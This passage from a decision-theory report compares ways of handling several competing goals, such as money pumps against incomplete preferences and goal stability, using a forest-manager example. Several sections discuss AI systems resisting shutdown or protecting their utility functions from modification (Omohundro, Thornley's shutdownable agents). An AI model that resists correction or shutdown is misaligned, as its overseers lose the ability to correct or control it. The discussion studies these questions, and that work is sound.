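where the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1. Suppose the forest manager aimed for 60 species, kept 40, and learns that similar forests kept 50. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her new target is 30 + 12 + 10 = 52. The models that fitted the teams' targets best gave results above a target a different effect from results below it.

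Studies differ on what most influences real firms' targets. Sinha and colleagues cite one in which the previous target had the greatest influence at a bank's branches, and another in which the main influences at a car manufacturer depended on whether it had met its target. These models describe how far each target moves, but not which target a firm will sacrifice when it cannot meet them all.

Airlines provide evidence on that question, because replacing aircraft with safer models is expensive. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* summarises a study of aircraft sales after accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, while those with high profits increased them by 29%, even though the profitable airlines could better afford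 replacements. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell aircraft.

The researchers conclude that firms react most strongly to whichever goal seems more important for their survival. This resembles an urgency order that depends on the firm's current position, with safety more urgent when profits are low. But a firm with a utility function could behave the same way. If another accident would bankrupt a weak airline but only embarrass a strong one, the weak airline has more to gain from replacing its aircraft. Survival would then be the single final goal, much as total profit was for the monopoly.

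Another airline study is harder to explain with a steady exchange rate. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* reports that accident risk was highest when airlines were very close to their financial targets and fell as they moved away in either direction. One possible reason is that managers spend less on safety when a small saving could decide whether they meet a target. With a steady exchange rate, an extra dollar would be worth about as much just below the target as well above it, so managers would have no special reason to take risks near the target.

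## Can an agent without a common scale be exploited?

Nobody in these studies chose the options to exploit the person deciding. A trader who knew an agent's preferences might exploit it with a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something worse than it began with. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete and transitive. If they are right, an agent with gaps in its preferences is making a mistake that others could profit from, and an agent that adjusts one target at a time may be too.

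### Paying to go round in a circle

The simplest money pump exploits cyclic preferences, which an agent can have if it ignores small differences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a man with a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the pay is much better. But he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes he has his original contract and $60 less.

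A professor who knew all the offers in advance could stop after the first change, because he would see that the second leads back to where he started. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first offers to leave the professor's contract alone for $20. If he refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards. He would accept the assistant post at the end, so he would accept the associate post, which he prefers, when it is offered. So he is now choosing between the associate post and paying $20. He pays, although he could have kept his contract for nothing by refusing all three offers.

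### Pumping an agent with a preference gap

Suppose the forest manager holds a lease, and a broker can swap it for leases on other forests. She accepts any exchange rate from 10 to 25 species per income level. As before, the scores at the two ends of this range determine which leases she prefers.

| Lease | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| (3,40) | 70 | 115 |
| (1,70) | 80 | 95 |
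| (3,30) | 60 | 105 |

She holds (3,40), and the broker offers (1,70). The offer scores higher than her holding at a rate of 10 and lower at 25, so she has a preference gap and may accept. He then offers (3,30) for (1,70), and she may accept again because she has a gap here too. She ends with the same income and ten fewer species, although she preferred (3,40) to (3,30) all along. A manager with a single rate would not make both trades, because the first requires a rate of 15 or less and the second a rate of 20 or more.

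The manager doesn't have to make these trades, however. If she stops at (1,70), the broker has only exchanged one lease for another, which may not be in his interest. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and considers it a poor way to exploit anyone. He also argues that a rational manager would refuse the first trade, because accepting it could leave her with (3,30), which is worse than the (3,40) she has, and could not lead to anything she prefers to (3,40).

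But he then constructs a pump that exploits this caution. Suppose the broker makes up to four offers for (3,40) and leaves as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | Lease offered for (3,40) | Where refusing could lead | What a cautious manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,35) | (3,30) or (1,70) | Accepts |
| 2 | (3,30) | (1,70) | Either |
| 3 | (1,70) | (3,40) or (1,65) | Accepts |
| 4 | (1,65) | (3,40) | Either |

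We can work backwards from the last offer, where the manager might choose either (1,65) or (3,40) because she has a gap between them. If she refuses (1,70) at the third offer, she might end up with (1,65), which is worse, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to (1,70). A cautious manager therefore takes (1,70). At the second offer, she is in effect choosing between (3,30) and (1,70), and she might choose either. If she refuses (3,35) at the first offer, she might end up with (3,30), which is worse, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to (3,35). So she accepts (3,35) immediately and loses five species, although she could have kept (3,40) by refusing every offer.

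### The assumptions behind the argument

Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, and that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to do this in even one possible situation. The rarity of brokers like this one is therefore no objection to his argument. This makes sense for a theory of ideal rationality, but it means the argument does not show that a manager with incomplete preferences is likely to lose anything.

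A more technical assumption is that gaps are symmetrical. If two options remain unranked when we make one slightly worse, they must also remain unranked when we instead make the other slightly worse. The manager's gap between (3,40) and (1,70) meets this condition.

The most important assumption, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options it can still reach. At the fourth offer, the manager has just refused (1,70), so accepting (1,65) would look foolish. Gustafsson replies that (1,70) is no longer available and that the manager should treat it as a sunk cost. She has no preference between the two remaining leases, so she may take either.

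Suppose the manager in the first, two-trade pump is certain she would refuse (3,30) if the broker offered it. Gustafsson's argument still implies that she is not permitted to accept (1,70), because it makes no assumptions about what she expects to do. He acknowledges that this may seem puzzling. It seems more natural to say that the first trade is safe if she knows she will stop at (1,70).

### Remembering what one turned down

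In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argued that none of the theorems usually cited shows that all agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that these "coherence theorems" did show this, which would be a reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, proved which preferences an expected utility function can represent, but their theorem doesn't address losses from having other preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

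One commenter replied that there are theorems relevant to coherence, even if people dispute their assumptions. This disagreement is partly about wording, since Thornley accepts that some theorems are relevant and only denies that any of them shows that an agent that doesn't maximise utility can be exploited. But the commenter also thought completeness was a reasonable assumption, and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system without it.

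Thornley argues that money pumps are not theorems of this kind either, because they need assumptions that an agent doesn't have to satisfy. He proposed that an agent with preference gaps should never choose an option it considers strictly worse than one it previously turned down.

In the two-trade pump, the manager turns down (3,40) when she accepts (1,70). She must then refuse (3,30), because she prefers (3,40) to it. The rule also protects her from the four offers. If she has refused (1,70), she can't take (1,65), so she keeps (3,40). If she has refused (3,35), she can't take (3,30). Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to (3,40) or (1,70). Neither is worse than (3,35), so she has no reason to pay the broker to leave.

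This rule never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows all the trades in advance, and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she has given up A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because she prefers A to B. This would conflict with her preferences if she also preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer A to both, so she would have foreseen ending up with something worse and kept A.

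The rule may fail if she doesn't know the trades in advance. She might trade (3,40) for (1,70), and the broker might then cancel that lease and leave her with only (3,30). Thornley would attribute this loss to her lack of information, not to a fault in her preferences.

Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He accepts that this policy would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational about deviating at the fourth offer, when the reason for the plan is gone. Thornley can concede this, because the manager may reliably decline (1,65) even if rationality permits her to take it. Predicting or designing an AI system's behavior requires knowing how it will choose, and a policy it reliably follows protects it whether or not rationality requires that policy.

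In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also argues that agents with gaps in their preferences can be rational over a sequence of choices. His example is a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari. If he is right, the relation between what an agent prefers and what rationality permits is less simple than usually assumed.

### A proof for longer sequences

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen tries to prove that a choice rule of this kind works in general. He distinguishes two forms of protection. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this. An agent with this second, stronger protection is *invulnerable*.

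Petersen's rule builds on one for single choices that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent eliminates every option to which it prefers another. If it is indifferent between a remaining option and an eliminated one, it eliminates the remaining one too. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds that the agent must not pick a plan that was strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. He calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality.

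In the two-trade pump, the manager can plan to end with (3,40), (1,70) or (3,30). She rules out (3,30) because she prefers (3,40). She may aim for either (3,40) or (1,70), and if she accepts (1,70), she still rules out (3,30).

The preferences don't have to be transitive, but they must satisfy a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. There must be no cycle in which every option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The professor's preferences violate this condition, while the manager's satisfy it. Petersen also assumes that preferences stay the same, that the sequence of choices is finite, and that the agent has exact probabilities for any chance events. He then derives results for agents with different amounts of foresight:

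- An agent that considers each trade in isolation is unexploitable when there is no uncertainty, even under Bradley's simpler rule. It may still blunder into (3,30), because nothing compels it to make the trades but nothing stops it.
- An agent that uses Petersen's rule to pick the best plan, without predicting whether it will later deviate, never ends with an outcome worse than another it could have planned for. This also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A broker who decides whether to call after guessing the manager's answer would violate this condition.
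- An agent that uses the rule and also predicts its own later choices has the same protection without this condition.

Petersen shows that an agent that follows Bradley's rule and reasons backwards from its later choices can still miss a sure gain, because it compares only the options at each stage. His result therefore depends on the comparison with earlier plans.

### The cost of a memory

So two managers with the same preferences and the same lease may have to act differently. A manager who has always held (1,70) may trade it for (3,30), but one who gave up (3,40) to get it must refuse. If the second manager retires and her successor doesn't know about (3,40), the broker can complete the pump. The same could happen to a program that keeps no memory of earlier trades.

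She doesn't have to remember every lease she has refused, however. If she has turned down (3,40), she can forget that she also turned down (3,35), because any lease worse than (3,35) is also worse than (3,40). She needs only a short list of the best leases she has refused, which she could leave for her successor. An agent with a single exchange rate needs no such list, so having gaps requires a little extra record-keeping.

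### Does the agent still have its gaps?

A second objection, from a reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that an agent protected in this way picks one acceptable plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it might go to the water if it faced the same choice again.

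The small-improvement test can also reveal the manager's gaps. If she sometimes takes (3,40) and sometimes (1,70), she may still take (3,40) when the other lease improves to (1,75), because (3,40) scores higher at a rate of 25. If she were indifferent between the original two leases, she would always take the improved one.

Sometimes the rule does make her choose consistently between leases she cannot compare. Suppose she must first choose between (3,30) and (1,70), and knows she can later swap (1,70) for (3,40). The rule then excludes ending with (3,30), because she can reach (3,40), which is better. She will therefore always begin with (1,70), although she has no preference between it and (3,30). Petersen points out that she remains free to end with either (1,70) or (3,40), so the gap in her preferences between those final outcomes remains. Both sides are right about this example, because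 only her first choice looks like a preference.

Options that she did not foresee can restrict her further. If she has given up (3,40) for (1,70) and (3,30) then appears unexpectedly, she must refuse it under an extended version of the rule. Petersen proves that some choices always stay open, however many new options appear. One of his results gives their minimum number when the options fall into groups such that any two options are comparable if they are in the same group and incomparable otherwise. The forest does not meet this condition, because the manager can compare both (3,40) and (1,70) with (1,20), which is worse than either, but cannot compare them with each other. Another of his results still applies to her. If the available leases are all unranked against one another and none is worse than any lease she has encountered, she may choose any of them.

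Another reader asked why anyone should build an agent with gaps in its preferences if an agent with complete preferences could have made the same sequence of choices. The gaps give no extra protection against traders. They have to be justified by other reasons, such as a person's inability to state a rate of exchange between two goals or a designer's wish that an AI system not care about certain outcomes.

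*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, it would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He argues that it would therefore be useful and would not resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also argues for abandoning completeness when utilities compete.

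Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different objection to such proposals, arguing that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce AI systems' performance and that existing arguments do not establish how serious the problem is. Petersen's results do not answer the performance objection, because an agent could be immune to every money pump and still perform poorly. The theory of gambles is also unsettled. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine a standard principle for comparing gambles when an agent has preference gaps.

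### Can a trader pump Selten's agent?

An agent that adjusts its targets one at a time can avoid money pumps without memory or foresight. The following argument is this report's, not Selten's. Suppose that the manager starts each round with targets equal to the levels her current lease delivers, and that every lease falls exactly on her grid of targets. She can keep her lease if she refuses an offer.

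- Her starting targets are feasible, because her current lease meets them. She therefore never has to lower a target.
- She accepts a new lease only if it lets her raise at least one target while still meeting all the others. Every trade thus improves some goal and worsens none.
- After any number of trades, her lease is at least as good on every goal as each lease she held before. None of those can dominate it.
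- No single offer she refused can dominate it either. Such an offer would also have been better than the lease she held at the time, and she would have accepted it.

She holds (3,40) and refuses (1,70) because it would lower her income, so the money pump never starts. If we take her to prefer one lease to another only when the first dominates the second, she automatically follows Thornley's rule. She needs no record of the past beyond her current targets, which her successor can read off the lease.

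However, her starting targets must match what she has. Suppose she holds (3,40) but always starts from the targets (1,30). In a year when species are urgent, she would accept (1,70). If income were urgent the next year, she would swap that for (3,30), which is worse than the (3,40) she began with, so the broker would have pumped her. Fees must also count against one of her goals. If the broker required an hour of paperwork for each trade and her time were not among her goals, she would ignore the loss.

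The grid leaves her less open to exploitation. If her lease earns 34,000 euros and her income target is 30,000, she might not notice a fee of 500 euros. But the broker could take at most 4,000 euros, because any further fee would take her below her target. An agent that ignores small differences between each offer and the last has no such limit on its losses.

### What the protection costs

The drawback of this protection is that the manager must refuse every exchange that would leave her worse off on any goal. If she has a forest with income level 3 and 40 species, she would refuse to exchange it for one with income level 2 and 400 species.

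In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a less strict rule for when an agent keeps what it has. His agent is unsure of the probabilities, so it considers a set of probability distributions. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) explains that agents with Bewley preferences follow a "for-all rule", preferring one option to another only if it does better under every distribution in the set. Bewley added an inertia assumption that the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. If we apply the same idea to exchange rates, a manager with rates from 10 to 25 would leave her current lease only for one that she prefers at every rate in that range. By transitivity, any series of such trades leaves her with a lease she prefers to the original.

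The table compares this manager with one who follows Petersen's rule and knows the offers in advance, and with one who uses Selten's procedure. In the last two columns, the manager considers one offer at a time.

| Lease held | Offers | Petersen's rule | Bewley's inertia | Selten's procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,40) | (1,70), then (3,30) for it | (3,40) or (1,70) | (3,40) | (3,40) |
| (3,40) | (2,66) | (2,66) | (2,66) | (3,40) |
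| (3,30) | (1,70), then (3,40) for it | (1,70) or (3,40) | (3,30) | (3,30) |

None of the three loses anything in the first row. In the second, 26 extra species outweigh the loss of one income level at every exchange rate from 10 to 25, so Bewley's agent accepts. Selten's agent refuses because it behaves like a Bewley agent that considers every positive exchange rate possible. The third row shows a drawback of inertia. Both cautious managers refuse (1,70), so they never get the chance to exchange it for (3,40), which is better than what they have. They are unexploitable in Petersen's sense but not opportunistic.

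A manager using Selten's procedure could do better in the third row if she knew both offers. She could treat (3,40) as feasible, raise her species target and make both trades. But she would have to hold (1,70) between the trades, leaving her with less income than she had at the start, and rely on the broker to make the second offer.

### When the trader can take the lease away

The argument depends on the manager being able to keep what she has. Suppose the broker owns the forest, cancels her lease on (3,40) and offers her a choice between (3,10) and (2,39). Neither meets both her targets. If species are her retreat variable, she lowers that target to 30, 20 and then 10, and accepts (3,10). She has given up 30 species to avoid losing one income level, although the other lease was better at any rate from 10 to 25 species per income level.

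Any agent, even one with a utility function, can lose when someone takes away its current position. But an exchange rate limits how much the broker can take. A manager with a rate of 15 gives (2,39) a score of 69, so she would accept a lease at income level 3 only if it had at least 24 species. The broker could take up to 16 species from her before she chose the other forest. If he cancelled the lease of a manager with rates from 10 to 25, he could offer her as few as 15 species, because below that she prefers (2,39). He can push Selten's agent down to the lowest species target on her scale, whatever the alternative offers.

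She could limit the damage by switching her retreat variable from species to income once the species target fell to some number, such as 30. The lease on (2,39) would then make the targets (2,30) feasible. This limit works like a reservation price, the lowest price a seller will accept. She wouldn't need a full set of exchange rates, but she would have to decide in advance how far to lower one goal before lowering another.

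## Which kind of agent keeps its goals stable?

If a broker cancels the manager's lease, the manager's goals can change as well as her holdings. If she lowers her species target from 40 to 10 and starts next year from the new target, she is no longer trying to keep 40 species. A manager with a utility function might have to accept the same lease, but she would still weigh income against species in the same way.

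### Why a maximiser protects its weights

Suppose the manager values an income step at 15 species and has chosen (2,60). A consultant offers her a free course that would make her value an income step at 25 species. She knows she would then choose (3,40).

At her present weight, (2,60) scores 90 and (3,40) scores 85. Taking the course would lower her score by 5 points, so she declines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their utility functions for the same reason.

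A maximiser tends to keep whatever weights it starts with, even if someone chose them badly, so the argument does not show that 15 is a good weight. A manager who already valued an income step at 25 species would refuse a course that lowered that value to 15, because she would lose 5 points by her own standard.

She also protects her weight only because it affects what she chooses. If the consultant could add six species to every plan, she would take the course, since she would then choose (3,46), which scores 91 at her old weight. In this forest, she has no reason to resist a change from 15 to 18, because she would choose (2,60) either way. She would resist it only if she expected to manage other forests where the two weights lead to different choices.

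The argument has two conditions. First, the manager must foresee how the course would change her choices; otherwise, she might attend for the free lunch. Second, she must judge those later choices by her present weight. If she used the weight she would have then, she would compare 90 with the 115 points that (3,40) scores at a weight of 25, and sign up. She would be even keener on a course that taught her a weight of 1,000, which would give (4,10) a score of 4,010. Tom Everitt and colleagues, who formalised Omohundro's argument in 2016, concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent meets both conditions.

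The first condition is hard to meet in full. Dennis (2020) points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. An agent that avoids every action it believes would change its utility function might therefore still change it by accident. The agent would nonetheless have a reason to protect that function.

Dennis's other objection is that real systems often don't pick the action with the highest expected utility. A program with little time or memory, for example, may do better to take a good enough action it can find quickly. Settling for good enough does weaken the agent's motive to keep its goals. If the manager were content with any score of at least 85, she would have no reason to refuse the course, because (3,40) scores exactly 85 at her old weight.

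### A committee that keeps what it has

An agent with preference gaps may also seem stable, because it often stays where it is. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes an agent that likes both mushroom and pepperoni pizza and won't swap either for the other. He models it as a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any change. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that it needs only finitely many members if there are finitely many options.

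A manager who accepts any rate from 15 to 25 and keeps her lease unless she prefers another is like a committee of two members with rates of 15 and 25. If she holds (2,60), the first member vetoes a move to (3,40). If she holds (3,40), the second vetoes a move to (2,60). Both members' preferences stay fixed, but the lease the manager ends up with depends on the one she started with.

Such an agent can look fickle to an observer who doesn't know its history. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent once we treat "New York, arriving from Washington" and "New York, arriving from Philadelphia" as different situations.

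### Would the committee gain by filling its gaps?

Wentworth later decided that such a committee would not last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that its members can all gain by signing a contract that fills the gaps in the committee's preferences. Their example has two people choosing a pizza, but the argument also applies to leases.

Suppose the manager is equally likely to start with (2,60) or (3,40). She then gets one offer, which is equally likely to be a lease on (3,40) or on (2,64). Both members prefer (2,64) to (2,60), since it scores 94 against 90 at a rate of 15 and 114 against 110 at a rate of 25. But (3,40), which scores 85 and 115 at those rates, is unranked against both (2,60) and (2,64). Under the contract, the first member stops vetoing moves from (2,60) to (3,40), and the second stops vetoing moves from (3,40) to (2,64).

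| Lease held | Lease offered | Result with vetoes | Result with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,60) | (3,40) | (2,60) | (3,40) |
| (2,60) | (2,64) | (2,64) | (2,64) |
| (3,40) | (3,40) | (3,40) | (3,40) |
| (3,40) | (2,64) | (3,40) | (2,64) |

The four cases are equally likely. Without the contract, the manager ends with (3,40) in two of them, (2,60) in one and (2,64) in one. With the contract, she ends with (3,40) in two and (2,64) in two, so each member's average score rises by one point. The manager now ranks (2,64) above (3,40) and (3,40) above (2,60), just as she would with a single rate of 22.

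If three quarters of the offers were instead for (2,64), moves from (3,40) to (2,64) would be three times as common as moves from (2,60) to (3,40). The members could then hold a lottery in which the second member gives up its veto with probability one third. This would again leave the chance of ending with (3,40) unchanged.

The argument applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another but cannot rank a third option against either. Wentworth and Lorell also show that preferences without this pattern fit a utility function, if we treat the agent as indifferent between any options it cannot rank. They conclude that only utility maximisers have no incentive to change their preferences.

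Wentworth and Lorell point out several weaknesses in their own argument. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no lottery that suits them both. The members are also short-sighted when they trade, since they never accept a worse lease in the hope of exchanging it for a better one, yet they look ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could still arise if a far-sighted designer, or evolution, shaped the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

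Commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* raised further objections. One was that some choices are irreversible, so a contract that leads through a middle option is useless if nobody can leave that option, as when it involves someone's death. Wentworth accepted that the agent would then be indifferent between signing and not signing. Another reader noted that contracts can be expensive to make, and that even free ones may fail because of the usual problems of bargaining with private information.

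### An agent that plans ahead

Thornley replies that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need the contract. If the manager holds (2,60) and knows that she could take (3,40) and then exchange it for (2,64), his rule for avoiding money pumps already rules out ending with (2,60). If she doesn't look ahead, she may miss the better lease, but she won't notice the loss and so has no reason to change her preferences.

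Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley replied that it can treat the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose that taking (3,40) gives the manager a 50% chance to exchange it for (2,64). Taking (3,40) and exchanging it if she can gives an average score of 89.5 at a rate of 15 and 114.5 at a rate of 25, while keeping (2,60) gives 90 and 110. Neither plan scores higher at both rates, so she has a gap between them and may follow either. At a 60% chance, the gamble would score 90.4 and 114.4, which is higher than (2,60) at both rates, so she would have to take it.

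One commenter thought that keeping (2,60) is still a mistake when the second offer has a 50% chance of coming. If it comes, the manager could have had (2,64), which is better. If it doesn't, she would have had (3,40), which is not worse. But Thornley pointed out that this way of comparing gambles produces a cycle, as the coin-toss example in the table shows.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
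| 1 | (3,40) | (3,40) |
| 2 | (3,39) | (2,62) |
| 3 | (2,60) | (2,60) |
| 4 | (2,59) | (3,42) |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads, and the two are unranked on tails, so option 1 is better by the commenter's standard. In the same way, option 2 is better than option 3, option 3 better than option 4, and option 4 better than option 1. An agent that wants to avoid cycles therefore has a good reason to reject this standard.

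Thornley's reply seems right for an agent that plans its own trades. He concedes that a designer may want to fill the gaps in the preferences of an agent that cannot plan, but only if the designer thinks some sequences of offers are more likely than others. Suppose taking one of two unranked leases leads to an improved version of the other, and the designer thinks each lease is equally likely to be that one. Whichever lease the designer makes the agent favour, the agent will miss the improvement half the time.

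### Does the agent have a reason to keep its gaps?

Thornley himself raised the problem that an agent may not protect its gaps, even if nothing pushes it to fill them. A manager who prefers (2,60) to (3,40) has a reason to refuse to take a course that would reverse her preference, because she would then choose a plan that she now thinks is worse. But if she has a gap between the two plans, the course would lead her to choose one that she doesn't now think is worse. She then has no reason to refuse, and a small incentive such as a free lunch might be enough to persuade her to take the course.

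This matters for Thornley's proposal (also in *The Shutdown Problem*, 2024) to give AI agents a gap in their preferences between early and late shutdown so that they do not resist shutdown. Unlike indifference, a gap could remain after either outcome is slightly improved. But if the agent can fill the gap without making itself worse off, it might later start resisting shutdown.

Thornley mentions two possible remedies that he had not yet worked out in detail. One is to train the agent to want to keep its pattern of preferences, though he would not want to rely on this. The other is an argument by Tim L. Williamson that an agent that fills its gaps will later make other choices that look bad by its present preferences. Thornley was not convinced by a short version of the argument but had not yet read the longer one.

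Whether filling gaps leads to bad choices depends on how the agent fills them. If the manager settles on a rate of 22, she keeps all her existing preferences. If she fills her gaps one by one, she might decide that (2,60) is better than (3,40) and that (3,40) is better than (2,64). Since she already prefers (2,64) to (2,60), her preferences would then form a cycle. This is a reason for her to fill gaps carefully, but not to leave them all open.

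### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to reform?

It's not obvious that an agent with cyclic preferences should change them. A trader can take its money and leave it where it started, which seems like a clear reason to change, but the agent preferred each trade to refusing it. From its point of view, the lost money bought a series of improvements, and it would need a reason to trust its dislike of the total loss more than its liking for each step.

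The problem is worse for an agent with inconsistent exchange rates. Suppose a manager sometimes treats an income step as worth exactly 15 species and sometimes as worth exactly 25, and accepts both judgements. At 15, (2,60) is as good as (3,45). At 25, (3,45) is as good as (2,70). She should therefore be indifferent between (2,60) and (2,70), although the second has ten more species and the same income. By repeating such steps, she could count almost any plan as equal to any other. She could then justify becoming less consistent as easily as becoming more consistent.

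A manager who prefers one plan to another only when the first is better at both rates does not have this problem. She ranks (2,70) above (3,45), and (3,45) above (2,60).

The pressure to become coherent may come from outside the agent. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that an agent going round a cycle might not care about its losses, since its preferences are satisfied at every step. We should expect advanced agents to avoid such cycles because something that penalises the losses, such as a training process, has selected against cycling. On this view, how coherent an agent becomes depends on which losses its environment penalises. If nobody offers the agent trades around a cycle, the cycle in its preferences may last indefinitely.

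### One bad year

Selten's agent can stop pursuing a goal even if no one modifies the agent. Suppose the manager treats income as urgent, retreats on species and has reached (3,40). She starts each year from the previous year's targets. Then disease spreads through the forest, and for one year no plan keeps more than 10 species at any income level.

She cannot meet (3,40), so she lowers her species target to 30, then to 20, and then to 10, which makes the targets feasible. She can now raise her income target, so she ends the year at (4,10). The next year the forest recovers and could again deliver (3,40). But income is already at the top of her scale, and the forest cannot keep 20 species at an income level of 4. She can raise neither target, so she stays at (4,10).

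A maximiser with a rate of 25 also chooses (4,10) in the bad year, because (4,10) scores 110 and (3,10) scores 85. After the recovery, (3,40) scores 115, so the maximiser returns to it. The table compares the two managers after diseases of different severity. The first column gives the most species the forest can keep in each bad year. Income levels that usually allow fewer species than this are unaffected.

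| Most species in the bad year | Selten's agent, bad year | Selten's agent, after recovery | Maximiser, bad year | Maximiser, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (3,30) | (3,40) | (4,10) | (3,40) |
| 20 | (3,20) | (3,40) | (4,10) | (3,40) |
| 10 | (4,10) | (4,10) | (4,10) | (3,40) |

In the milder bad years, Selten's agent changes her plan less than the maximiser does. She lowers her species target by only 10 or 20 and raises it again when she can. The maximiser gives up 30 species in every bad year, because the extra income is then worth more to it than the species it could still save. But a severe enough shock permanently changes the targets of Selten's agent, while the maximiser's choice after the recovery depends only on the plans available then.

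A different urgency order wouldn't prevent this drift after a bad year. If species were urgent, she would first try to raise the species target from (3,10), fail, and raise income instead. She could avoid the drift by starting every year from the same modest targets, such as (1,20), which lead her to (3,40) in any normal year. But she would lose the protection against money pumps that she gets by starting from her current position. A manager whose starting targets don't match what she holds can be open to a money pump if her urgency order changes from year to year.

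The manager with rates from 15 to 25 does better. After the recovery, she prefers both (2,60) and (3,40) to (4,10), so she leaves (4,10) even if she usually keeps her current plan. But she may move to either one, so she could start at (3,40) and end up at (2,60). The bad year can shift her only between plans that she does not rank against each other.

### Fixed goals and moving targets

Selten's agent keeps the same two goals, urgency order and retreat variable throughout the bad year and the recovery, and only her targets change. But her fixed list of goals would be little comfort to someone who relied on her to keep 40 species.

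She may also protect some parts of this system better than others, because without a ranking of whole plans she can object to a change only if it would lead her to miss a target she has now. Suppose that, while she holds (3,40), the consultant offers a course that would make her stop caring about species. If she can foresee that she would then choose (4,10), she has a reason to refuse, because that plan would miss her present species target. Once she has drifted to (4,10), the same course would no longer lead her to miss either target. A course that only changed her urgency order would make no difference at (3,40), where she can raise neither target.

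### Is it a failure to revise a goal?

The maximiser's stability is an advantage only if its goals deserve to be kept. Some philosophers think people can revise even their final goals for good reasons. Henry Richardson argued that we can reason about final goals by making them more specific, so that they fit together better. For example, the manager might start with the vague aim of a healthy forest and decide that it means enough birds of each species to survive a hard winter. Elijah Millgram argued that people can learn from experience what is worth wanting. A manager who spends time among the birds for the first time might discover that they matter more to her than she expected.

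Edmonds's example of the soldier who can no longer reach his destination comes from a 1995 paper by Millgram. Edmonds accepts that we could keep a single utility function by giving the impossible goal a utility of zero or an infinite cost. But he thinks that "utility" would then no longer mean usefulness, and that the model would no longer describe how the soldier decides.

We can test whether the soldier has dropped the goal by reopening the road. If he still values the destination as much as before, he should set out again. If he has replaced it with another goal, he may continue with that one. The same test can distinguish the two managers after the bad year, although Selten's agent has lowered a target rather than dropped a goal.

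Edmonds also suggests that an agent with several incommensurable aims has to learn what its practical goals are. It forms a rough model of what it should pursue and tries it out. If two models work equally well, the agent may switch back and forth between them even when its surroundings hardly change. A utility function would need a complicated shape to reproduce this behaviour. But if Edmonds is right, such an agent may have rather unstable goals for a while, even if it is learning sensibly.

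Not every adjustment to circumstances is sensible. In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in the 1980s to discuss adaptive preferences, which change to fit what a person can get, without the person choosing the change. If the manager comes to believe after the bad year that ten species were always enough, she is reasoning like the fox, because she has learned nothing about birds except that she couldn't keep them.

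Selten's agent can stay at (4,10) without making this mistake. She would still take extra species if they didn't reduce her income, while a fox who really believed the grapes were sour would leave them even if someone put them at his feet. But the two can be hard to tell apart when every extra species reduces income. It would help to ask the manager why she lowered her target, and whether she would endorse the change if she knew its cause. The soldier can say openly that he gave up on the destination because the road was closed, but the fox has to deny that he gave up on the grapes because he couldn't reach them.

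### Could an AI system revise its own goals?

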